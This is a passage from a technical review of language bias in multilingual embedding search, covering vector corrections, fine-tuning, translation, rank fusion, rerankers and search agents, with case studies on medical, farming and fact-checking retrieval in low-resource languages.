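| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.688 → 0.700 | 0.597 → 0.661 | 0.461 → 0.605 | 0.629 → 0.668 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.874 → 0.876 | 0.824 → 0.831 | 0.836 → 0.839 | 0.775 → 0.780 |

With English questions, only multilingual E5 seems to need the correction. Across four such tests, the correction raised its average score from 0.633 to 0.737, but raised the averages of five other models by only 0.002 to 0.015. A developer who tested gte-Qwen2 only in English and Chinese would see almost no bias and could miss how much worse it does with Vietnamese and Hindi questions.

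Part of these gains comes from finding more translations of the same passage, which matters little to most users. The European Parliament speeches among the four tests are a better guide because they are not translations of each other. On those speeches, multilingual E5's score rose from 0.367 to 0.442.

BGE-M3's results barely change in the table, yet it missed 44% of the Arabic laws it should have found for English questions. Amiraz and colleagues suspect that tests based on Wikipedia hide such weaknesses because the models were trained on similar text. If so, a model that does well on Belebele may still be biased when searching a company's own documents.

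The correction can also be too strong. Multilingual E5 did best at a strength of 0.6, while the other models did best at 1. When Jang and colleagues raised the strength for only one language, the search found more relevant documents in that language, but beyond some point these displaced relevant documents in the others. The method requires the language of every document to be known. It also moves all the documents towards one query language, so a service with users in many languages would apparently need several versions of its index, or a matching correction for the queries.

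*Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) reports that an earlier, simpler form of the idea, subtracting each language's average vector, also worked well on the test by Roy and colleagues. Kim and colleagues were more selective. They trained a small network to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few active units from a long list, switched off the units that were active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts, and converted the result back into an ordinary vector. For multilingual E5, this raised the average nDCG@20 on their Belebele test from 0.536 to 0.653. Rewriting the vectors without switching anything off gave only 0.541, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the language units. Chinese questions improved from 0.340 to 0.695, but Russian ones only from 0.274 to 0.277. On another test, Russian rose from 0.797 to 0.896, so the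 poor Russian results on Belebele may be due to a problem with that part of the test.

### Training on several languages at once

Developers can also prevent the bias in training, but adding wrong answers in other languages is not enough and can make it worse. If the right answer is always in the question's language, the model learns to detect languages, as in the second row of the table from Roy and colleagues. *Towards Best Practices for Training Multilingual Dense Retrieval Models* (2022) recommends keeping each batch in one language for this reason, and *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) still does so, while varying the topics within a batch. One-language batches avoid rewarding the bias, but the model does not learn from them to compare passages across languages. To learn that, it needs some questions whose right answer is in a different language and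 whose wrong answers include some in the question's own language.

In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, the version trained on mixed pairs lost some accuracy within languages, scoring 0.79 on the one-language pools against 0.86 for the best version. They left open whether better training could avoid the loss, but newer results suggest that it mostly can. In the MIMO experiment, training on pairs in different languages greatly improved mixed-language search with almost no loss of accuracy within languages. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment training improved search between English and Greek in both directions and also raised the score for Greek questions on Greek passages from 80.5 to 86.8 (nDCG@1). On the same test, the score for German questions on German passages fell by 1.6 points.

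Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025), in *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, trained models to distribute their scores over the documents in the same way for a query and its translation. They used the titles of European Parliament debates in 24 languages as queries and the speeches as documents. For a model based on XLM-R, the mean reciprocal rank over the first 100 results rose from 46.5 to 61.0 out of 100, although for Maltese queries it fell from 40.6 to 34.9. Training models to give a query and its translation similar vectors was less effective, and it lowered the score of a model based on multilingual BERT from 35.6 to 24.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to this method ignoring the documents when it moves the query vectors.

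For an existing collection, correcting the vectors is the easiest of these remedies to try. A quota is a reasonable fallback if the collection has two or three languages with similar numbers of documents. Retraining the model addresses the cause, but it requires computing all the document vectors again.

### When users want their own language

Favoring the reader's language is often useful, because most people would rather read an answer in their own language than an equally good one in another. Strong alignment allows this, because it only requires relevant passages to rank above irrelevant ones. In the Arabic example, a bonus of 0.01 would put an Arabic answer ahead of an equally good English one and still leave the irrelevant Arabic passage, at 0.69, below the English answer. A bonus larger than the difference in relevance would put the irrelevant Arabic passage above the English answer.

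People may prefer to exclude results in languages they cannot read, although translation software has weakened the case for doing so. Roy and colleagues give the example of a Thai speaker who wants to know whether a library has private meeting rooms, when only an Arabic review mentions them. They argue that even a poor translation of a relevant result is often more helpful than a less relevant result in the user's language. In RAG, the user may never read the passages, so there is less reason to favour those in the user's language, although *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) documents language preferences in the models that write the answers.

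The language of a question can also suggest what the user needs. Someone who asks in Portuguese how to file a tax return probably wants the rules of Portugal or Brazil, and an English page about American taxes is irrelevant however closely it matches the words. In the data of Park and colleagues, Korean Wikipedia held the marked evidence for 0.8% of all questions, but for 12.5% of those that a language model had linked to Korean-speaking places. If the embeddings have a built-in bonus for documents in the question's language, it applies equally to the tax question and the question about a child's fever. With a separate setting, such as the adjustable strength in the correction by Jang and colleagues, a developer can favour local documents for the tax question and search all languages equally for the fever question.

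## What works best for a language that current models serve poorly?

The best remedy depends mainly on the language of the documents and on whether anyone can produce training data. If questions and documents share a language, the safest first step, which requires no training, is to combine keyword search with a multilingual embedding model. Fine-tuning can bring much larger gains, but mostly on documents like those in the training data. Translating questions into English to search English documents works fairly well, but translating English questions into the poorly served language works badly.

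### Translate, then search

A search engine can translate each question into the language of the documents, or translate all the documents in advance. Translating questions is easy to set up, but it delays every search and gives the translator only a few words of context. Suppose a football fan in Tanzania asks "Simba imeshinda ligi mara ngapi?" (how many times has Simba won the league?). Simba is a club, but the word also means "lion". If the software translates the question as "How many times has the lion won the league?", the query loses its most important keyword, the club's name. Translating documents takes far more computing, but the translator has whole paragraphs as context, and a name it gets wrong in one place may be correct elsewhere in the text.

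Much of the evidence comes from NeuCLIR, a series of evaluations at the TREC conference that covered Chinese, Persian and Russian news. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports 274 submitted sets of results in 2024 alone. The table compares the methods on NeuCLIRBench, which pools the queries from all three years, and on CIRAL, the test with African news and blogs. The queries are in English, and the scores are average nDCG@20.

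| Method | Chinese, Persian, Russian | Hausa, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, questions translated | 0.376 | 0.146 |
| BM25, documents translated | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| Best single embedding model, no translation | 0.555 | 0.392 |

Direct search with embeddings does best on both tests, but only with a good model. On the news articles, Lawrie and colleagues measured 0.289 for e5 Large, well below BM25 with translated documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* reports that BGE-M3 was the best embedding model on average across the four African languages, but in Yoruba it scored 0.425, below BM25 with translated documents (0.445). The translations in that study came from a fairly small, older model, so better translation software might narrow direct search's lead. Goworek and colleagues found that models trained specifically for cross-lingual search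 benefit little from document translation, and that their advantage is largest for low-resource languages and pairs of languages with different scripts.

Many people need to search English text with questions in their own language. A Twi speaker in Ghana, for example, will find most information online in English. In AfriQA's 2023 tests, searching with the original Twi question found an answer in the first ten results 21% of the time. Translating the question into English with Google Translate raised this to 58%, and human translation raised it to 67%.

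*MargEmbed-Akan* (Annan, Aziz and Moore, 2026) tested newer models on 1,221 of those questions and a smaller collection of 5,357 English passages. Gemini Embedding scored 66.6 (nDCG@10, out of 100) with the Twi questions and 86.9 with human translations of them. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 53.4 and 86.2. So searching directly with Twi questions now works reasonably well with the right model, but translating them into English as well as a human does would still add at least 20 points.

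The study did not include machine translation. In a 2023 test, search with Google Translate scored 87% as high as search with human translation. If that ratio still held, Gemini with machine-translated questions would score about 76, higher than any model in the study scored with the original Twi questions. This is a rough estimate, because the older test used a different measure and searched all of English Wikipedia. But it suggests that translation is worth trying before training a model, at least for searching English documents with questions in a poorly served language. The translated questions should then go to a good embedding model, since BM25 scored only 69.2 even with human translations.

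### Combine BM25 with embeddings

The scores of BM25 and an embedding model are hard to add directly, because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed limit. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{k+r_i(d)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the rank of document *d* in the *i*-th list of results, and *k* is a constant, usually 60. A document missing from a list gets no score from that list.

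Suppose BM25 ranks passage A first because it repeats the question's words, but the embedding model ranks it 40th. Passage B is fourth in one list and sixth in the other. Their scores are:

- A: 1/(60 + 1) + 1/(60 + 40) = 0.0164 + 0.0100 = 0.0264
- B: 1/(60 + 4) + 1/(60 + 6) = 0.0156 + 0.0152 = 0.0308

Passage B comes first because both methods rank it fairly high. With a much smaller *k*, first place in a single list would count for more, and Passage A could come first.

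Combining an embedding model with BM25 can improve search even when the embedding model is the weaker of the two. *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi* (2026) cites this as a finding of Mr. TyDi, an earlier multilingual search test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, found the same with 4,946 questions about Greek Wikipedia. BM25 scored 0.644 (nDCG@10), their Greek embedding model 0.564, and the two combined 0.672. The share of right passages in the first ten results rose from 73% with BM25 alone to 78% with the combination. On documents from fields the Greek model had been trained on, it outscored BM25, and adding BM25 still raised its score from 0.667 to 0.680.

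These gains are modest, but a keyword index needs no GPU and no training. When the query and the documents are in different languages, BM25 helps only if the system also translates. An embedding model that is close to random in the language could push good results down the ranking, so it is worth comparing the fusion with BM25 alone.

Fusion can also combine several embedding methods, which does work across languages. On NeuCLIRBench, Lawrie and colleagues fused three neural models and got a cross-lingual average of 0.590, compared with 0.555 for the best of the three alone.

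### Fine-tune a multilingual model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos built their Greek model from the smaller version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Embed, which does not officially support Greek. They had no human labels for which documents answered which questions, so they created the training pairs in four steps:

1. Two large language models wrote about three questions for each chunk of a document. The prompts included real users' questions, because the models otherwise tended to write short, keyword-like queries.
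2. The researchers treated the chunk as the right answer to its questions. In an audit, 97% to 99% of the questions asked for details that appeared in the chunk.
3. Qwen3-Embedding-8B searched the same field for similar chunks to use as hard negatives. The researchers skipped the first few results, which might also answer the question, and anything nearly identical to the right chunk.
4. They removed negatives that were in fact right answers and grouped the pairs by question, which left 65,773 training records.

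The fine-tuning allowed texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The common limit of 512 would have cut off the end of the text in about 87% of the pairs.

The table shows nDCG@10 on documents from the training fields and on Greek Wikipedia, which was not part of the training data. The first column gives the average score across tests on energy, law, finance and a general set.

| System | Energy, law, finance, general | Medicine | Greek Wikipedia |
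|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 1 billion parameters, as released | 0.362 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on Greek | 0.835 | 0.687 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.680 | 0.594 | 0.650 |
| BM25 | 0.757 | 0.660 | 0.644 |

Fine-tuning turned a nearly useless model into the best one in the fields it was trained on, although its small lead over BM25 in medicine could be due to chance. The model also improved greatly on Wikipedia, so it must have learned to handle Greek in general, but it still performed worse there than BM25 and the much larger Qwen model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its contracts therefore can't count on the same advantage with its customer emails.

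The test questions favour both BM25 and the fine-tuned model. Language models generated them from the passages, so they share many words with the right answer, which helps BM25, and they resemble the questions used to train the fine-tuned model. In an internal check with real users' questions, the fine-tuned model led BM25 by about 0.04, half its lead on the synthetic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not publish the details of this check.

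The method also requires a language model that writes the language well. Researchers working on Amharic avoided this requirement by fine-tuning on headlines and articles, and saw large gains. For Twi, Annan and colleagues first trained AfriE5, the African version of multilingual E5, on synthetic Twi data. This did not improve search with standard Twi spelling, and it made English search worse.

They then used distillation across languages, with AfriE5 as the teacher. AfriE5 scored eight passages for each English question. Software translated the question into Twi, and they trained a copy of AfriE5 to give the same passages the same scores for the Twi version. They also trained the copy on the English questions to preserve its English performance. This approach needs a usable translator and a teacher that is good at English search, but the teacher does not have to handle Twi well. With 35,495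 questions, it raised the score on the AfriQA questions from 66.6 to 71.5, while the English score fell by an insignificant 0.5.

The training data included questions typed without the letters ɛ and ɔ, which are missing from many keyboards. On such questions, the new model led AfriE5 by 8 points. Fine-tuning can therefore adapt a model to the way people type, which may be missing from a general multilingual model's training data. Annan and colleagues did not test the parts of the method separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They advise treating the new model as a research model because the translation model's licence rules out commercial use.

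### Train a smaller model for one language or region

A small model for one language can be worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than a large multilingual one, because it costs less to run. The Polish models that Dadas and colleagues released in September 2026 range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The 68-million-parameter model scored 59.0 on the Polish tests, almost matching the large Arctic-Embed 2.0 (59.2), which is about eight times its size. Even the smallest model scored higher than BM25 (50.1 against 45.7).

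In the first of three training stages, the models learned to reproduce a larger teacher model's vectors for English texts, both from those texts and from their Polish translations. They then learned to reproduce the teacher's similarities between Polish texts. In the last stage, they trained on questions and passages, with a reranker instead of people judging which passages were relevant. The reranker scored up to 48 candidates for each question. The researchers used high-scoring passages as right answers and middling ones as hard negatives, and discarded the rest. In preliminary experiments, these labels worked better than the original ones.

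Dadas and colleagues used the same approach for EuroDense, a model with 435 million parameters for nine European languages. Among the multilingual models they tested with fewer than 1 billion parameters, it had the highest average score and led in seven of the nine languages. The last stage of training added only 0.45 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.1 for the Polish models. The researchers suggest the curse of multilinguality may be part of the reason.

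Polish was a favourable case because the teacher model was already very good at it and a 27-billion-parameter language model could translate about 20 million texts into it. In a language that the teacher or the translator handles poorly, the method would probably pass that model's mistakes on to the student model.

A regional model may be more realistic for such languages, because it can help even those it was not trained on. AfriE5's training did not include Twi, but it scored 66.6 on the Twi questions, compared with 59.1 for multilingual E5.

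### Add a reranker

On CIRAL, reranking BGE-M3's first 100 results with GPT-4.1 raised the average score from 0.392 to 0.493. On NeuCLIRBench, the best reranker raised the score of the fused results from 0.590 to 0.654.

Weaker rerankers can make search results worse. In the same NeuCLIRBench results, Qwen3's smallest reranker lowered the score to 0.489. On CIRAL, an open model called RankZephyr lowered BGE-M3's average to 0.365 when it read the original African-language passages, but raised it to 0.477 when it read English translations. The stronger GPT-4.1 gained much less from translation, improving from 0.493 to 0.511. A practical compromise would be to search the original documents and translate only the 100 candidates for the reranker, rather than the whole collection.

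Results for Greek also varied. NVIDIA's standard reranker made no measurable difference in a test with 750 questions, but it added 0.032 in a second test with 2,580 questions. A version fine-tuned on Greek added 0.061 in the second test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend always comparing a reranker with the unchanged order of the first search, because comparing two rerankers cannot show whether either improves on that order.

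A reranker also cannot recover a passage that the first search missed, so the first search limits how well it can score. On CIRAL, perfect ordering of BGE-M3's 100 candidates would have scored 0.754, compared with 0.646 for the candidates from BM25 and translated documents. Current rerankers are still far below these limits.

### Do search agents make embeddings less important?

Language models can now translate a question, search, read the results and search again. If they can correct a bad search themselves, the quality of the embeddings might matter much less.

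The best evidence for this view comes from *MARS* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to search the raw text of document collections in several languages with ordinary computer commands, without any embeddings. Across eight languages, it answered 40.6% of trivia questions exactly right, compared with 25.4% to 27.2% for three systems that combined the same language model with embedding-based search. Its answers took about as many tokens as those of the best of the three, so its advantage did not come from writing much more.

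The comparison is less favourable to agents than it looks. At least two of the three rival systems used multilingual E5, an older model with a strong language bias. The languages tested also have plenty of text, and the gains varied. With a smaller version of the language model, the agent beat the simplest embedding system by 10 points in English but only 1 in Thai. Without special training, the larger model answered 3% of Chinese questions as an agent, compared with 13% for the simplest embedding system.

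Names were a major obstacle, as in translated keyword search. Even a correct translation can miss documents that spell the name differently. When the agent searched for names from a translation service, 39% of searches found nothing. The share fell to 24% when it reused names from passages it had already found.

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better search tool helps the same agent. They took 830 difficult English questions and had GPT-5.4 translate the supporting documents, so that most questions needed evidence in another language. Even though it could search dozens of times, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 17% of the questions correctly with BM25, compared with 42% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

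For four African languages (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu), a smaller agent based on Qwen3.6 answered 11% of the questions when it had to search and 87% when the researchers gave it the right documents. In Yoruba, the figures were 7% and 94%. The agent could evidently use Yoruba documents, but it rarely found them. Because the researchers translated only the supporting documents, these probably competed with many irrelevant English ones, which tend to rank higher when the question is in English. The test may therefore make searching a collection entirely in Yoruba look harder than it is.

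More searching helped, but it was inefficient. At its highest effort, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question and answered 15% of questions correctly when the documents were in various languages. It reached the same accuracy with two searches per question when the documents were in English.

Agents also have to choose which languages to search in. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that require finding people, places or other things whose names are listed in different languages, none of them English or Chinese. Ten agents used Google to answer them, with a limit of 1,000 steps or six hours per question. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 69.7% correctly. In about two-thirds of the classifiable errors, the agent had not searched or read pages in all the languages it needed. Only 2% of the classifiable errors occurred after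 strong evidence for the answer had appeared. The questions are deliberately unusual, so most users would run into this problem less often.

Newer agents will probably get better at choosing which languages to search in and at using what they find. But an agent can only reread documents that some search has returned, and each extra search takes time and usually money. Agents reduce the need for good embeddings most in languages where other kinds of search already work well. For a language such as Yoruba, improving the first search still seems more promising than relying on better agents.

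### The double bind

Communities whose languages have little digital text often also have little computing power, a problem researchers call the low-resource double bind. Developers with plenty of computing power can partly make up for missing data by having large models translate texts or write questions, and those with good data can manage with a small model. A community that lacks both can't easily do either.

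The final training run may need very little computing power. Annan and colleagues trained their Twi model in 34 minutes on a single L4, a relatively modest data-centre GPU, and the model answers a search in about 18 milliseconds on an older GPU. But the training relied on a translation model, large sets of English questions and AfriE5, all of which others had already produced. The Greek embedding model also needed only one GPU, but one of the language models that wrote its training questions has 550 billion parameters. Training a separate Greek model to write answers took almost 33 hours on four NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are much more powerful than the L4. For EuroDense, Dadas and colleagues translated 20 million texts into all nine languages to create a training collection of about 180 million.

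Most of these expensive steps have to be done only once. If developers publish translated training data and regional base models, a university or small company can often do the rest. Publishing only the finished model helps its users but makes it harder for others to adapt the method. Running costs remain a problem, especially for languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces.

### Which option suits which conditions

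Making any of these choices requires a small test set of real questions with known answers in the language, because the results above change with the documents and the direction of the search. Building one also costs much less than training the wrong model.

| Conditions | Best option to try first | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and documents in the same language, no training data | BM25 combined with a multilingual embedding model | Low | A very weak embedding model can make BM25's results worse |
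| Questions in the poorly served language, documents in English | Translate the question, then use a strong embedding model; compare with direct search | One translation per search | Wrong names and rare terms |
| Questions in English, documents in the poorly served language | Direct search with the best multilingual model | Computing the document vectors once | Some models barely know the language |
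| Specialised documents and a language model that writes the language well | Fine-tune on synthetic questions, and keep BM25 | Creating the data, then hours on one GPU | Smaller gains on other kinds of documents |
| Little text in the language, but usable translation from English | Distil from English questions, starting from a regional model | Under an hour on one GPU in the Twi case, plus translation | Translation errors and licence restrictions |
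| Many searches or weak hardware, with a good teacher and translator | A small model for the language or region | High once, low per search | The model learns the teacher's mistakes |
| Right documents often in the first 100 results but not near the top | A strong reranker, if necessary with translated candidates | An extra model run for every search | Weak rerankers lower the score |
| Difficult questions that justify a long search | A search agent with a good search tool | Dozens of searches per question | It may never find the right documents |

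## What do these differences mean for people who use AI in other languages?

Poor search does the most harm when an answer depends on something the language model has not learned, such as a local rule, a pesticide dose or the contents of a company's files. It may do little harm when the answer is a widely known fact. Better embeddings would remove only part of the disadvantage for people who use other languages, because the models that write answers also treat documents differently depending on their language, and many languages have few good documents to find.

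### From a failed search to a wrong answer

People using an ordinary search engine can see when the results are irrelevant and try other words. In a RAG system, the user usually sees only the answer. If the search returns the wrong passages, the language model may report that it found nothing, answer from its training data, or repeat something from an irrelevant passage. In the last two cases, a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so a Swahili speaker may be unable to tell that the search failed.

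A simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect:

$$\text{accuracy}=R\,a+(1-R)\,b$$

*R* is the chance that the search finds the evidence, *a* is the model's accuracy with the evidence, and *b* is its accuracy without it. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. The search works well in language A and badly in language B.

| Type of question | Language | *R* | *a* | *b* | Accuracy |
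|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules | A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Local rules | B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Well-known facts | A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.845 |
| Well-known facts | B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

If *a* and *b* are the same in both languages, the difference in accuracy is the difference in *R* multiplied by (*a* − *b*). For local rules, the difference is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points. For well-known facts, it is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 points, because the model can answer most of those questions from memory.

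Real systems can do worse than the formula predicts. Amiraz and colleagues put English questions about laws to a system that used multilingual E5 for search. When the law was in English, *R* was 0.88 and accuracy was 70%. The language model without search scored 27% across all the legal questions, so the formula gives *a* as about 0.76. For Arabic laws, where *R* was 0.41, the formula then predicts 47% accuracy. The actual accuracy was 22%, lower than the model's score without search.

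One likely reason is that a failed search gives the model irrelevant passages that can mislead it, so *b* should be the accuracy after a failed search, which may be lower than the accuracy without any search. But even if every failed search had led to a wrong answer, the formula would still predict about 33%, so the system must also have lost some Arabic evidence that the search did find, either when the reranker cut the 20 passages to five or when the model wrote its answer.

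### Medical questions in six languages

*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2026) compares how well the same models answer medical questions when given evidence in different languages. The study used 125 multiple-choice questions from Spanish exams for doctors, which already existed in English, French and Italian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into Basque and Kazakh, and native speakers corrected the translations. Nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions with and without web pages found through a Cohere search service. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the nine models.

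| Evidence | Spanish | French | Italian | Basque | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 54.4 |
| In the question's language | 75.6 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| In English | 77.2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| Half in each | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 40.4 for Kazakh evidence alone, but its nine individual scores average 48.2.)

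With evidence in both languages, scores in Basque and Kazakh caught up with those in Spanish, French and Italian, and with the 76.0 the models scored in English using English evidence. Spanish, French and Italian scored 1 to 2 points lower than with English evidence alone, but a single question is worth 0.8 points, so that loss is too small to support a general rule. When Yeginbergen and colleagues searched with Google instead, Spanish again lost about 2 points, but French gained 0.8 and Italian 1.6. Basque and Kazakh gained 6 to 9 points with both search services.

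The models were less accurate with only Kazakh evidence than with no evidence. Accuracy fell for all the Qwen models, and Qwen3-32B dropped from 64.8% to 35.2%. The search service returned nothing for 22% of the Kazakh queries and 18% of the Basque ones, compared with about 1% of the English ones. Google returned nothing for 31% of the Kazakh queries and 55% of the Basque ones, and a better embedding model can't help when the relevant pages don't exist.

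It is less clear why adding Basque pages to English ones helped so much when Basque pages alone helped so little. The extra pages may have contained facts that the English ones lacked, or the Basque text may have helped the models connect Basque terms in the question with English terms in the evidence. The second explanation is slightly supported by another experiment, in which Yeginbergen and colleagues replaced the web pages with background text that language models had written from memory. Average accuracy in Basque was 66.2% when this text was in English alone and 70.4% when it was in both languages. In Kazakh, it rose from 64.2% to 71.3%.

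The study also shows that a large model can need search in one language but not in others. In English, Spanish, French and Italian, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 81.6% without evidence and 81.8% with English web pages, so search made almost no difference. In Basque, the same model scored 53.6% without evidence, 65.6% with English pages and 81.6% with pages in both languages. The questions were the same, so the model had learned much of the medicine but could not apply it reliably to questions in Basque. A developer who tests a chatbot in English could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't need search.

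These are multiple-choice exam questions, and a language model wrote the search queries. Patients describe their symptoms less precisely and have no list of answers to choose from. The experiment also tested whole web search services, so it measures how useful evidence is in each language more directly than it measures the quality of any embedding model.

### Advice for farmers

Official farming advice in Bangladesh uses scientific terms, while farmers describe what they see. A farmer might ask why a chickpea plant's leaves are turning yellow and drooping, when the relevant document discusses wilt disease. Reza, Maria and Nimi tested how much this difference affects search in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026). They turned 284 official publications in Bengali into 2,882 short entries and matched each of 900 questions with the entry that answers it. The table shows the percentage of questions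 for which that entry appeared in the first ten results.

| Search method | Farmers' wording | Formal safety questions | Questions built from facts in the entries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 9.3 | 97.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 |
| BGE-M3 with late interaction | 21.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 48.7 |
| BM25 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |

The overall scores are almost equal, but Gemini is nearly perfect when someone asks about a pesticide by its product name and nearly useless when someone describes a sick plant. Combining BM25 with Gemini raised the overall score only to 53.9%. If software could choose the best of the three methods for each type of question, it would find about 66% of the entries.

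Bengali itself doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for Gemini. When Reza and colleagues translated all the questions and entries into English, it scored 44.2% overall, slightly lower than in Bengali. Other models did much worse in Bengali. The large multilingual E5 found 28.4% of the entries, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 24.1%, and two older multilingual models found fewer than 1%.

Reza and colleagues blame the difference in vocabulary for Gemini's failure on the farmers' questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because BM25 depends even more on shared vocabulary and did about as well on these questions as on the others. The scoring may be part of the problem. As in the Amharic test, only one entry counts as right for each question, so a useful entry about the same disease could count as a miss. The farmers' questions also came from an earlier dataset that software apparently helped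 to write, so questions from a real advice line could give different results.

A small set-up mistake can harm results as much as a poor model can. Google's service has separate settings for search and for comparing sentences. With the sentence-comparison setting, Gemini's overall score fell from 46.4% to 6.3%. A small team with no Bengali test questions might release a system with this mistake without noticing.

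*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a multilingual WhatsApp chatbot for farmers that combines readings from sensors in the field with written advice. At each of two sites, the researchers observed the farmers for 15 days, then gave them a dashboard for 15 days and the chatbot for another 15. The farmers had largely stopped using the dashboard by its second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. Some also acted on its answers, for example by postponing irrigation. The trial suggests that a familiar app and plain language matter a great deal. However, it was short, and because the chatbot always came last, the farmers had already had a month to get used to the project. The trial also didn't measure how much the quality of the search contributed.

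Two other systems let people speak their questions, so people who cannot read can use them. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) presents a Bengali telephone service that combines speech recognition, embedding-based search and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a chatbot for Indian farmers that accepts speech and text in Hindi and English and responds in under six seconds on average.

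Letting people speak their questions widens access but adds another step that can fail. If speech recognition preserved the meaning of 80% of questions and the search found the evidence for 90% of those, *R* would be at most about 0.72, assuming that the search never finds the right passage for a garbled question. Speech recognition may also be weakest in the languages where search is weakest, because both depend on training data.

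### Finding claims that someone has already checked

False claims often return in another language after fact-checkers have checked them. To avoid repeating work, they can search a database of earlier fact-checks for one that matches a new post. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on 1,239 pairs of posts and claims. Multilingual E5 ranked the right claim first for 38.8% of posts and among the first 20 for 88.5%.

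The effect of a search error depends on who uses the results. A fact-checker who reads 20 suggestions per post would find the earlier fact-check for almost nine in ten posts, and would have to check the rest from scratch. A platform that automatically attached the first result would often attach the wrong one, which could mislead readers or put a warning on a true statement. If the search missed the match and the platform attached nothing, the false post would keep circulating without a label.

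The similarity scores are little help in catching such mistakes. The top results from multilingual E5 nearly all scored between 0.8 and 1, whether or not they matched the post. The result that most often came first was a fragment of computer code that had entered the database by accident. It appeared among the first 20 results 159 times. Using Qwen3 8B to judge the candidates raised the share of posts with the right claim in first place to 63.1%.

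Vykopal and colleagues do not break down the embedding search results by language, so readers cannot tell which speakers' posts the search misses most often. They give results for each language only for the later step, in which a language model decides whether a post and a claim match. They tested this step on 16,000 pairs, half with the post and claim in the same language and half with them in different languages. The score, out of 100, is the average of the F1 scores for matching and non-matching pairs.

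With English instructions, Qwen3 14B scored 85 in English and 86 in Burmese, and its scores ranged from 77 in Serbo-Croatian to 91 in Bulgarian. There are only about 400 pairs of posts and claims per language, so small differences mean little, but the scores don't simply follow the amount of text in each language. The scores differed more clearly depending on whether the post and the claim were in the same language, averaging 85.2 when they were and 78.2 when they were not. Translating the instructions into Burmese lowered the Burmese score by 26 points. A moderation team in Myanmar would probably get better results by writing its instructions to this model in English, even for Burmese posts.

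### When the right documents are not enough

Even a perfect search would not guarantee the same answer in every language. *Linguistic Nepotism* tested what models do once they have the right documents. The researchers took 792 statements from English reports, each citing a document that supports it. They gave a model the statement and all the documents, and checked whether it predicted the number of the supporting document. In each trial, they translated only the supporting document and left the others in English.

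All six models did best when the document was in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 to 9 percentage points for Spanish and French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The researchers call this a preference for English, but poor comprehension may explain some of it, since a model that handles Swahili badly would also have trouble recognizing that a Swahili document supports a statement. Either way, a Swahili source is less likely to be credited, and readers are less likely to follow the link to it.

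The pattern changed when the questions were in languages other than English. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. Matching languages can therefore help a model pick out the right source, but it can also lead the model to choose an irrelevant one. In a test with English questions and two documents, one relevant and one irrelevant, the models chose the relevant document less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English.

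Differences in citations matter more when the documents disagree, which Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Where's Waldo?*. They collected about 12,000 questions about facts that appear in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the corresponding English one. They tested each model only on questions that it could not answer from memory and whose facts were newer than its training data. The model received both articles and answered each question once in English and once in the other language.

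When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five commercial or larger models found it in the other article almost regardless of the question's language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse in English. In this situation, better search would help many users directly, because the stronger models can use a document in another language once they have it.

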